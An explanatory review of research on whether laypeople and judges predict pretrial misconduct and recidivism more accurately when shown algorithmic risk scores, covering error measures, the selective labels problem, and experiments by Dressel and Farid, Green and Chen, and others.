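# Whether judges and laypeople predict better when shown algorithmic risk scores

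## Risk scores, human decisions and how to tell whether a combination is more accurate

A criminal risk score is a number or category that estimates the chance of a later event, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. A formula produces it from recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. Many courts in the United States show these scores to judges and leave the decision to them. The case for doing so rests partly on an old finding in psychology, supported by decades of studies, that statistical formulas usually predict behaviour better than people do. It also rests on the hope that a judge with both the score and the defendant in front of her will predict better than either the judge or the formula alone. That hope needs separate evidence, because an accurate score doesn't necessarily make the people who see it more accurate.

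### From recorded facts to a decision

Before trial, a judge decides whether to release a defendant and whether to require cash bail, which the defendant forfeits by missing court. The risks are failure to appear (missing a court date) and new criminal activity (a charge or arrest for a new offence before the case ends). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial tool, scores both, and scores new violent criminal activity separately. At sentencing, a score can help a judge identify low-risk people for alternatives to prison. Parole boards consult scores when deciding whom to release early.

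Most of these tools are simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most use classical statistics rather than machine learning. The PSA, for example, uses nine factors. Its designers apparently estimated each factor's weight by logistic regression, a standard way of turning several facts into one probability, and then rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

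Turning a score into a recommendation takes two more choices. Someone sets a threshold, the level of risk above which the court treats a person as high risk, and someone chooses the action to recommend on each side of it, such as release without cash bail for people below it. Whether a 35% chance of a new arrest is high is a question of values, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, and statistics cannot settle it. A judge's departure from the recommendation, towards either leniency or severity, is called an override.

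The same review separates prediction from decision. Call the outcome $Y$ and the recorded facts $X$. The tool's prediction is $f(X)$. The judge's prediction is $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ is private information (facts that she can see and the score does not use, such as signs of remorse) and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. She then makes a decision $D$, which may depend on more than her prediction. A judge who imprisons a low-risk man for a grave crime may have predicted his future accurately but thought that he deserved prison. Bail decisions are a cleaner test of judges' predictions. In the setting that *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes, the law directs judges to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct before trial, and it bars other aims.

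Studies can compare three ways of deciding: a human alone, a human with the score, and the score alone, meaning that the court follows the recommendation in every case. A tool that predicts better than judges may still fail to help them, because they ignore it or override it in the wrong cases. A judge who predicts worse than the tool overall might still improve on it when she sees its score, if her private information lets her spot the exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared bail judges with an algorithm that the judges had not seen, so they could not tell which of these would happen.

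### Counting errors in an invented court

Suppose a tool sorts a court's 100 defendants into a low-risk group of 50 and a high-risk group of 50. If all of them were released, 5 people in the low-risk group and 20 in the high-risk group would offend.

A false positive is a person whom the court treats as high risk, by detention or cash bail, and who would not have missed court or offended on release. A false negative is a person whom the court treats as low risk and who then misses court or offends. The misclassification rate is the share of all cases that are errors of either kind:

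$$\text{misclassification rate} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Here is how four rules perform in the invented court. The row for random releases gives the average result.

| Rule | Released | False positives | False negatives | Errors | Errors if a false negative counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain the whole high-risk group | 50 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
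| Release 10 of that group at random | 60 | 24 | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| Release 10 of that group, of whom only 2 would offend | 60 | 22 | 7 | 29 | 36 |
| Release everyone | 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The score in this example is informative because people in the high-risk group are four times as likely to offend as people in the low-risk group. Yet a court that follows the score makes 35 errors, compared with 25 if it releases everyone. Most people even in the high-risk group would not offend, so detaining any one of them is more likely to be a mistake than releasing them. A judge who releases 10 people from the high-risk group by drawing lots therefore reduces the errors to 33 on average. An analyst who compared her 33 errors with the 35 from following the score would wrongly credit her with insight into those cases.

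A judge's overrides should be compared with random overrides at the same release rate. The judge who picks 10 people to release, of whom only 2 would offend, makes six fewer errors than the recommendation would have, but two of those six come from leniency and only four from choosing well. Angelova and colleagues use the same reasoning. They argue that a judge who overrides only because she wants a different release rate should, at that rate, show the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. If the score has more than two levels, the judge can be held to a harder benchmark, which is releasing the ten people with the lowest scores in the high-risk group. She might do better than random selection but worse than this benchmark.

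The last column shows what happens if a false negative counts double. Releasing everyone falls from best to worst, and the lottery, which had beaten the recommendation, now loses to it. In general, if a false negative counts $w$ times as much as a false positive, releasing a person with risk $p$ costs $wp$ on average and detaining that person costs $1-p$, so release is better whenever

$$p < \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

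The ranking flips because the high-risk group, at 40%, falls between the 50% threshold that equal weights give and the 33% threshold that double weights give. No dataset contains the right value of $w$. A strict judge and a lenient one may agree about every defendant's risk and differ only about $w$.

The judge who chooses well does better than the lottery however the two kinds of error are weighted, because she has fewer false positives (22 against 24) and fewer false negatives (7 against 9). When two rules release the same number of defendants from the same group, the one that makes fewer errors of one kind must also make fewer of the other. This is a strong reason to fix the release rate before asking who is more accurate.

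### Measures that do not depend on the threshold

The misclassification rate has another weakness, which shows up when the event is rare. If 5% of people reoffend, a rule that predicts that nobody will is right 95% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures ranking only. Pick at random one person who goes on to reoffend, $X_1$, and one who does not, $X_0$. With $r$ as the predicted risk, the AUC is the chance that the prediction ranks the reoffender higher, with ties counting half:

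$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big(r(X_1) > r(X_0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(r(X_1) = r(X_0)\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented score has an AUC of 0.70, which doesn't change when the threshold moves. Real tools have similar AUCs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and the commercial tool COMPAS.

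A good ranking can still come with bad probabilities. If a tool doubled every risk it reported, its AUC would stay the same, but a judge who took the figures at face value would detain far too many people. Calibration is the property that matters here: of the people whom a tool puts at 40%, about 40 in 100 should reoffend. The Brier score takes in both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

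$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. In the invented court, a forecaster who gives each low-risk person 10% and each high-risk person 40% scores 0.165. One who ignores the groups and gives everyone the overall rate of 25% scores 0.1875. Improvements on this measure tend to look small, as this one does even though the risk score separates the groups by a factor of four. Some experimenters pay participants according to one minus the squared gap, so higher is better in their results.

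Accuracy and leniency do not determine how errors are distributed between groups. A disparity is a difference in treatment or error rates between groups, whatever its cause. A second hypothetical set of 100 defendants has 80 people rated low-risk and 20 rated high-risk, with the same 10% and 40% rates of offending. A given score therefore corresponds to the same chance of offending in both sets. But a court that detains everyone rated high-risk will detain 40% of the people in the first set who would not have offended (30 of 75), and only 14% of those in the second (12 of 84). Such a disparity can appear when groups differ in their overall rearrest rates, even if accuracy is unchanged and the calculation is unbiased.

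The rates themselves may mislead, however, because studies usually count arrests or convictions, and many crimes lead to neither. Sharad Goel, a computational social scientist then at Stanford, told Scientific American (*Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*) that rearrest for low-level crime depends on where police patrol, and that they patrol mostly in minority neighbourhoods. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because courts record them directly.

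### Outcomes that nobody observes

The table above assumes that someone knows what all 100 defendants would do on release. No real court knows this, because when a judge detains a man before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains that the data contain outcomes only where an earlier human decision let them happen. A court that detained the whole high-risk group would see its 5 false negatives in the crime figures but could not count its 30 false positives.

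We can't assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score if the judge acted on information that isn't in the data. For example, two defendants may both be 22 with one prior arrest, and the judge may have detained one of them because of threats to a witness that the data don't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this combination of missing outcomes and a judge who has information the algorithm lacks as the hard case for determining whether an algorithm would improve on people. Missing outcomes affect the risk tools too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes these tools are meant to predict.

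One way round the problem is to choose at random which cases the judge sees the score for, as researchers did with the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that judges without the score release 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 15 offend, and judges with it release 75 of another 100, of whom 16 offend. False negatives rise by one, and correct releases rise from 55 to 59. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released, so four more correct releases mean four fewer false positives. The net change is three fewer errors, which can be calculated without knowing the total number of false positives. This assumes that the score affects what defendants do only through the judge's decision. Because judges with the score also released five more people, the result doesn't show whether they chose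 better or merely released more. The design also can't fully show how accurate the score alone would have been, since following it may mean releasing people whom the judges detained.

The other way relies on two facts: many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and judges differ in leniency. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The analyst knows which of the lenient judge's 90 went on to offend. The analyst can have an algorithm pick the riskiest 10 of them for detention, then compare offending among the remaining 80 with offending among the strict judge's 80. Because the release rates match and the cases are alike, the difference reflects skill at choosing whom to detain. The data don't show what the 10 defendants detained by even the most lenient judge would have done if released, so the analyst has to make assumptions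 about them or extrapolate. Angelova and colleagues extrapolate across judges to test overrides in a large city.

### What people achieve without a score

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by asking people to make predictions about defendants whose outcomes researchers already know. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used this approach to challenge COMPAS. They drew 1,000 defendants from a set of 7,214 in Broward County, Florida, and recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's age, sex, current charge and past record, predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Twenty participants judged each defendant.

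Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average, COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, and a majority vote of the 20 participants was right 67% of the time. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes the gap between COMPAS and the majority vote as statistically no difference. A second wave of participants, who were also told the defendant's race, did about as well when their answers were pooled (66.5%). The study also found that a formula with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which has 137 features by the study's count. Equivant, the company that distributes COMPAS, objected that the paper mischaracterized its product.

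The headline result was that laypeople match a commercial tool. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, in the journal Federal Probation, emphasised that the algorithm was more accurate than individuals and as accurate as a group of 20, which matters because a judge is an individual. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the data and found that individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. He also treated the share of the 20 who voted "will reoffend" as the crowd's probability, and found it badly calibrated and overconfident compared with two statistical models. That criticism seems weaker than it looks, because if 19 of 20 people each think reoffending is slightly more likely than not, the vote share is 95%, even though none of them thinks the probability is that high.

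Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, avoided the difficulty by asking participants directly for probabilities, on a 30-point scale, and paying them according to a version of the Brier score. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. On the original data, with feedback after each answer, they got nearly the original result: 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. They then tried three more datasets, in which reoffending was less common, and withheld feedback from a random half of the participants. In two of the datasets, they also gave some participants ten additional risk factors, such as employment and drug use, from a tool called the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R).

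In all three new datasets, people did worse than the algorithms. The gap was widest for violent rearrest, which happened in 11% of cases. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without it 60%. These figures need careful interpretation, because predicting that nobody will be rearrested is also right 89% of the time. Participants mainly erred by overestimating the overall level of risk, even though the experimenters repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was. Only feedback on their own answers lowered their estimates.

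How well people rank defendants by risk is a better measure of their skill. Given only a few facts, people ranked defendants about as well as a regression that used the same facts. Adding more facts improved the regression's rankings but barely changed people's. In a sample of probationers for whom participants saw the fuller descriptions, the half that participants thought riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. A random half would include 50% on average. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R included 74%, and the riskiest half according to the regression included 80%.

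Researchers disagree about how much the 2018 result depends on feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say laypeople's good performance was likely an artefact of it. The replication does not quite support their view, since participants without feedback still reached 62% on the original data, only two points lower than those with it. The even split between people who were rearrested and people who were not, together with the very short descriptions, probably helped participants more. Farid replied in Scientific American that judges and probation officers build up knowledge over years, so feedback may be a substitute for that experience. However, Lin and colleagues note that judges may never find out what happened to the people they released.

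Dressel's other objection, that 65% to 70% accuracy is a low standard for sending someone to jail, holds however that dispute is resolved. Both experiments also tested laypeople rather than judges, used tidy summaries without lawyers or a defendant present, and didn't show participants a score. They therefore provide baselines for a human alone and a score alone. Dartmouth reports that the participants and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of defendants. Combined with their accuracies of 67% and 65.2%, this implies that at least one of the two was right for about 81.5% of defendants. A person who saw the COMPAS prediction and always knew when to trust it could therefore have done far better than either alone, but someone who couldn't tell when to trust it would have gained little from seeing it.

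## Laypeople predicting rearrest with a score in front of them

Dressel and Farid's participants, like those in the replication, never saw a score. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people on Mechanical Turk how likely each of a series of defendants was to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and showed about half of the participants a statistical score for each defendant. Those who saw the scores predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the scores alone.

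### The defendants and the score

The defendants came from US Department of Justice records on 151,461 people arrested for felonies between 1990 and 2009 in 40 of the country's 75 most populous counties. Green and Chen kept the 47,141 adults who had complete records, were listed as Black or white, and had been released before trial. Keeping only released defendants avoids the selective labels problem, but it also excludes everyone a judge had detained. In this group, 15.0% were arrested again before trial and 20.3% missed court. Green and Chen counted either as a violation, and 29.8% had at least one.

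The researchers trained a model on 80% of these records using gradient boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The model used age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions and previous failures to appear, but not race or gender. Participants would see its output, rounded to the nearest 10%, as the score.

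On the remaining 20% of records, the model had an AUC of 0.67, about the same as the tools courts use. It was also well calibrated for both races. Scores ranged from 10% to 60%, and at each level Black and white defendants committed violations at statistically indistinguishable rates. With a threshold of 50%, the false positive rate was 7.0% for Black defendants and 4.6% for white defendants, a disparity that can arise even when a model is well calibrated.

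The researchers drew 500 defendants for the experiment from the same held-out records. Of these, 60.6% were Black and 29.8% had committed a violation. To protect privacy, the researchers chose only people whose listed traits matched those of at least two others in the data. This removed the most unusual defendants, who are probably the cases where a person is most likely to notice something that a formula handles badly.

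### The task and the payment

In June 2018, 601 people completed the task. Green and Chen excluded those who failed an attention check or needed more than three attempts at a comprehension test. Of the 554 who remained, 304 saw the risk score and 250 did not. About 80% were white, 7% were Black, and two thirds had a college degree.

Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, drawn at random from the 500, and estimated each one's chance of a violation on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The profiles gave the five facts the model used, plus race and gender, which the researchers included because judges see them too. Both groups read the same profiles, except that one group also saw a sentence with the score.

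Everyone earned $2 for taking part and could earn up to $2 more for accuracy. The reward for each prediction was one minus the squared gap that the Brier score averages, and participants received 8 cents times that reward. If the defendant's true chance of a violation is $p$, the average reward for answering $q$ works out as

$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

The middle term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The last term is the expected loss from answering anything other than $p$, so a participant maximizes her expected payment by reporting what she believes. Someone who thinks the risk is 30% can expect 0.79 by saying so and 0.75 by saying 50%. But the stakes were low: the difference between people with and without the score was worth about 6 cents over a whole session.

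### What the score added

The last row of this table is a calculation from the 29.8% violation rate; the others are Green and Chen's results.

| Way of predicting | Average reward | False positive rate at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Human with score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |
| Answering "30%" every time | 0.791 | 0% |

The differences among the first three rows are far too large to be chance. To express how much of the score's advantage people captured, the paper treats the human-alone result as a floor and the score-alone result as a ceiling, and asks how far up people with the score climbed:

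$$\frac{0.786 - 0.756}{0.807 - 0.756} \approx 0.59.$$

The share was 58.7% for Black defendants and 59.7% for white defendants. The false positive rate was about 39% for both groups.

People shown the score captured 59% of the advantage, but they would have earned slightly more by answering 30% for every defendant, as the last row shows. They may still have been able to tell defendants apart. The Brier score penalizes estimates that spread further than the evidence supports, so someone who ranks defendants quite well but answers 10% and 90% can score worse than someone who always answers with the average. Green and Chen do not report an AUC for their participants, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better ranking and how much from making extreme guesses more moderate.

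The same doubt applies to the false positive rates. Few defendants had scores of 50% or more, so anyone who stayed close to the score would rarely call a person high risk. The paper gives no false negative rates to compare with the improvement. The reward is better evidence that people became more accurate, because it reflects errors in both directions.

People who saw the score still fell 0.021 short of it in reward. Their predictions averaged only 1.4 percentage points above the score, and a uniform increase of that size would reduce the reward by about 0.0002, about a hundredth of the shortfall. Nearly all of the shortfall must come from adjusting the score up for some defendants and down for others when the score was closer to the truth.

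### Why copying would have paid

The formula for the average reward also explains why those moves reduced participants' rewards. Let $r$ be the score, and suppose that it is the best estimate of the risk that can be made from the facts in the profile. For a participant who knows only those facts, $p = r$, so any answer $q$ other than $r$ loses $(q-r)^2$ on average, and she can beat the score only by luck.

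Individual results fit this. Of the 304 people shown the score, 195 earned less than they would have by copying it for all 25 of their defendants, 72 earned more and 37 earned exactly the same, presumably in most cases because they did copy it. With only 25 predictions each, some people would beat the score by luck alone. When Green and Chen asked how people had used the scores, 156 described a strategy. The 79 who started from the score and adjusted it averaged 0.79, as did the 58 who formed their own view first. The 9 who ignored it averaged 0.77. The 10 who always followed it, one of whom explained that it was "probably smarter than I am", had the highest average, 0.81.

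The experiment did not perfectly meet the argument's conditions. Participants saw race and gender, which the model had not used. Race could add little, because the scores were calibrated for both groups. Gender might have added something. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that tools that ignore it overestimate women's risk. The model, with an AUC of 0.67, may also not be the best that anyone could build from five facts. But these gaps left people only a little room to improve on the score, and they lost much more accuracy elsewhere.

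The score contained almost nothing that wasn't already in the profile, but it helped by weighing those facts. A person reading about a 24-year-old with three prior arrests and a drug charge has to judge what those facts imply about the risk of rearrest, while the model had learned this from tens of thousands of cases.

People did put a good deal of weight on it. For each defendant, Green and Chen compared the average prediction without the score, $c$, the average prediction with it, $t$, and the score itself, $r$:

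$$\text{influence} = \frac{t - c}{r - c}.$$

If people without the score predict 50% on average, the score is 30%, and people with it predict 38% on average, its influence is 0.6. The average influence was 0.61, excluding 112 defendants for whom the score was too close to the average prediction made without it to give a stable ratio. Influence differs from the share of the score's advantage that people captured, which was 59%. Because the reward depends on squared distances, a group in which everyone moved 61% of the way to the score would have captured about 85% of its advantage. People captured less because their predictions varied. They matched the score exactly in 40.8% of predictions and must have been far from it in many of the others.

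Participants were more likely to predict a higher risk than the score for younger defendants, for people arrested for violent crimes, and for people with more prior arrests and convictions or a previous failure to appear. Green and Chen describe this as essentially double-counting, because the score was already based on these factors.

An example shows how much double-counting can lower a participant's reward. Suppose the overall risk of rearrest is 30% and a defendant's record properly raises it to 50%. A participant correctly estimates 50% from the record, then sees a score of 50% and treats it as independent confirmation. The record multiplied the odds by 7/3, from 3:7 to 1:1, and she now multiplies them by 7/3 again, reaching 7:3, or 70%. Although her estimate and the score were both right, combining them lowers her expected reward by 0.04, nearly twice the average shortfall in the experiment.

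Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a general model around this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. They conclude that when a person and an algorithm draw on largely the same evidence, either the person alone or the algorithm alone does better than the person shown the algorithm's output. The score alone did best in Green and Chen's experiment, which is consistent with that conclusion. But correlation neglect can't be the whole explanation, since participants predicted a lower risk than the score (32.3% of predictions) more often than a higher one (26.9%).

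### Judging the score and themselves

Green and Chen tested whether participants could tell when to rely on the score. Defenders of scores in court often argue that judges can do this and that they have the final say. At the end of the session, participants rated their confidence in their own predictions at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. More confident participants had made worse predictions, after adjusting for their group, background and other survey answers (p = 0.019). Participants who saw the score also rated its accuracy and fairness. Neither rating was significantly related to the score's actual accuracy on their 25 defendants or to the gap between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

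The test of whether people could judge the score was very hard. The score's average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 between participants, but everyone saw the same model, so the differences reflect which defendants each participant drew. As the paper describes the task, participants did not learn any defendant's outcome, and it is hard to see how they could have known whether they had drawn an easy set. The confidence result is more worrying, because people who are most confident when they are least accurate will depart from a score in the wrong cases. Participants did have a fair idea of how much the score had influenced them.

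### Race and the pull of the score

When the score was higher than what people without it had predicted, people shown the score raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white defendants. The score was higher by an average of 11 percentage points for both races, but they raised their predictions by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. When the score was lower, they lowered their predictions by an average of 14 points for both races.

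Green and Chen report the racial difference mainly in terms of how strongly the score influenced predictions. When the score was above the unaided average, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The paper's best-known figure is that this influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants (p = 0.02, 95% CI for the difference 0.02 to 0.25). The 1.2-point difference in the predictions themselves was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). It became significant when the researchers analysed every prediction separately (7.7 points against 6.4, p = 0.003), but that analysis treats repeated predictions about one defendant as independent, which probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The effect was concentrated among defendants whose score was about 10 points above the unaided average.

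Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the finding as a disparate impact on high-risk defendants, which is a little imprecise. The study divided defendants by whether their score exceeded what unaided people had predicted, so a defendant with a score of 30% could be in the group whose scores were above those predictions.

Departures from the score followed the same pattern. Participants went above it in 30.0% of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29.2% and 37.2%, respectively. On average, they ended 2.4 points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. Race was no longer significantly associated with these departures after adjustment for the score and the defendant's record. The Black defendants in the sample had more prior arrests on average (4.2 against 2.4) and more often had a previous failure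 to appear (33.0% against 19.3%), so counting a record twice raises predictions about them more. But in the analysis of influence, race was still associated with upward moves after similar adjustments. The evidence for a direct response to race is therefore mixed, though double-counting would produce a disparity even among people who ignored race.

These figures describe how people responded to the score, and don't by themselves show that it widened the overall gap between the groups. Accuracy improved by nearly the same share for both groups. Even so, people shown the score had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black and 9.0% for white defendants. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports that unequal responses by race recurred in a second set of experiments, which added loan applications and several ways of presenting the score.

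### From a written profile to a hearing

Judges have more experience than these participants and are probably less willing to take advice. Green and Chen cite research in which people with more expertise were less inclined to accept advice, and a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. If judges give a score less weight than laypeople do, they will benefit less from it when it is right. The 59% figure and the influence of 0.61 therefore don't transfer to a courtroom. The participants also didn't have to decide whether to release or detain a defendant, and the same estimate of risk can count for more or less in that decision.

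The tendency to overweight a conspicuous fact seems more likely to carry over to judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues found that real bail judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and treated low-risk defendants as high risk when it was serious. Judges who see a score will usually also see the charge and the record, so they could also count them twice.

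The effect of a hearing on the racial result is less certain. Green and Chen suggest that the result could be stronger in court, where a judge sees a defendant's face and name instead of reading one word in a profile. However, in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), an experiment with crowd workers, adding a photograph and a race label changed predictions of reoffending in different directions depending on the set-up. In one study, participants gave higher risk ratings to defendants described only in text than to those shown with a photo and label. In another, which mixed the two kinds of profile, they gave lower ratings to the defendants without photos. Women taking part rated Black defendants as less likely to reoffend than white ones.

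The most important difference between Green and Chen's participants and judges is that a judge may know things the model doesn't, such as a new job, a relapse or a threat to a witness. The participants had almost no such private information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) states that whenever people know something a model doesn't, the two together have the potential to beat either alone. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), which used ratings from Mechanical Turk workers who had also seen only a few recorded facts, notes that private information can make judgement worse as well as better.

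Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to see what the experiment could not measure. They separate the losses a person incurs by following algorithmic advice too often or too seldom from those incurred by following it in the wrong cases. A person who has a good score and no private information should follow the score every time, so picking cases well has no value. A judge who has information the score leaves out should follow it less often, and the skill lies entirely in choosing the right cases.

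People can know something relevant that the recorded data lack, even when they predict worse than a score. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for such knowledge. The test pairs cases that look nearly identical in the data, swaps the human decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and repeats this many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all of the shuffled ones, the people must have used information missing from the data. The test gave strong evidence that emergency doctors used such information when deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, although a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

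A bail judge could be in the same position as those doctors. Under the reward that Green and Chen used, changing a score improves the prediction when the true risk, given everything she knows, is closer to her estimate than to the score. Suppose the score is 30% and she says 50% because she has heard of a threat to a witness. Her prediction is better than the score if the threat puts the true risk above 40%. But if she says 50% because of a long record that the score already includes, the best estimate is still about 30%, and her change makes the prediction worse.

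## Whether timing, explanations and warnings make people use a score better

Most of the laypeople in Green and Chen's first experiment would have earned more by copying the score than they did by adjusting it. Courts leave the decision to judges, so they can't tell them to copy the score. But they can change when judges see the score, what explanation and warning come with it, and whether judges learn how past defendants behaved. Several research teams have tested such changes on laypeople.

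People shown a score can err by ignoring it when it is right or following it when it is wrong. A format that makes them trust every score a little more will reduce the first error and increase the second. If the score is right in most cases where they disagree with it, their overall accuracy will still rise, even though they are no better at telling right scores from wrong ones.

### Six formats for the same score

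A broad comparison of formats comes from Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). On Mechanical Turk, 1,156 people predicted whether defendants would violate the terms of pretrial release, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default on loans from the company Lending Club. Each participant judged 40 people, with the same 0% to 100% scale and the same reward rule as in the earlier experiment. Green and Chen assigned participants at random to six conditions:

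- Baseline: the written profile alone.
- Plain score: the profile and the score as a number, the usual arrangement in courts.
- Default: the same, but with the answer form already set to the score. Some jurisdictions do something similar by making judges justify every override.
- Update: the participant answers from the profile alone, then sees the score and answers again.
- Explanation: the score, with a list of the facts that had pushed it notably up or down. Green and Chen thought that this might stop people from counting those facts twice.
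- Feedback: the score, and after each answer the news of what the person actually did.

The last row of this table is calculated from the share of people in each sample who violated release (32.3%) or defaulted (26.0%). The other figures are Green and Chen's.

| Way of predicting | Average reward, pretrial | Average reward, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
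| Update, answer before seeing the score | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Update, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering "30%" every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Default and Explanation did not differ significantly from the plain score in either task. People predicted better with Update than with the plain score, and worse with Feedback. With Update, they achieved 60% of the score's advantage over Baseline in the pretrial task, up from 46% with the plain score, and 82% for loans, up from 68%. The improvement is small in absolute terms. The pretrial result (p = 0.041) could be chance, since it is one of several comparisons, but the similar result for loans (p = 0.019) makes it more believable. Someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have done almost exactly as well as people using the best format.

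Much of Update's benefit came before participants saw the score for the person they were judging. In the pretrial task, their first answers beat Baseline by 0.022 and their final answers beat it by 0.032. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the scores for earlier defendants had trained them. People who had seen only those earlier scores did about as well as people who were shown the current defendant's score (0.772 against 0.774). This suggests that much of the benefit to laypeople comes from learning how common violations are and how rarely an extreme estimate is sensible. Experienced judges might have less of this to learn.

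Feedback did harm because a defendant either violates release or doesn't, which makes even a good estimate of 30% look wrong afterwards. On the first defendant, 42.9% of participants in the pretrial task matched the score. After they had seen one outcome, the rate dropped to an average of 26.4%, and they began to answer 0% much more often. Someone who believes the risk is 30% but answers 0% loses 0.09 of expected reward, which is more than the gap between Baseline and the score alone. Lin and colleagues' participants saw no score, and feedback taught them how low the overall risk was. People who see scores already have a guide to the overall risk, so for them the noise in single outcomes may outweigh what feedback teaches them.

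Participants showed little ability to tell good advice from bad. More confident people did not predict better in any condition, nor did people's ratings of the score's accuracy rise with its actual accuracy. In three of the five pretrial formats that included a score, people relied on it less when it performed better. The only encouraging result was for loans, where people who saw explanations relied on the score more when it performed well.

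Green and Chen conclude that people can't be relied on to catch an algorithm's errors, although courts often assume they can. The evidence that people rely more on less accurate scores is weaker than it looks, though. Low risks are easier to forecast under this scoring rule, so a calibrated score of 10% earns 0.91 on average and one of 50% earns 0.75. People who are merely reluctant to believe very low scores will therefore seem to distrust the most accurate ones.

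### Committing to an answer first

Psychologists would expect the timing of a score to matter because of anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little. If people anchor on a score, having them answer before they see it should reduce its influence. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* with 531 people on Mechanical Turk, who each judged 40 offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. About 42% of the offenders in the sample were rearrested within three years. Participants judged the first 14 without a score and learned each outcome. For the next 25 they received no feedback. About half of the participants saw the score together with the profile, while the rest answered first, then saw the score and could revise their answers. Everyone gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction,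 and could earn a bonus for each.

People who answered before seeing the score ended up an average of 13.3 percentage points from it, while people who saw it immediately ended up 16.1 points away, the reverse of what anchoring would predict. The two groups were about equally good at ranking offenders and at making yes-or-no predictions, which were right 57.6% and 57.4% of the time, respectively. The score alone was right about 66% of the time, and predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 58% of the time.

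Green and Chen's gain from Update may be compatible with Fogliato and colleagues' null result. If Update works mostly by moderating extreme estimates, the improvement won't show up in a measure of ranking. The Pennsylvania participants could also learn the overall rearrest rate from 14 rounds of feedback before they saw any score.

Comparing participants' probability estimates with their yes-or-no predictions helps to explain how advice can influence people without improving their decisions. Among participants who answered before seeing the score, seeing it moved their probability estimates an average of 37% of the way towards it but changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions. The share of predictions that matched the score's classification rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. Participants saw the score only as a probability, and many did not treat 50% as the dividing line. In about a quarter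 of the cases where they put the risk below 50%, they still predicted a rearrest. A participant might therefore lower her estimate from 55% to 45% after seeing a score of 35% and still predict a rearrest.

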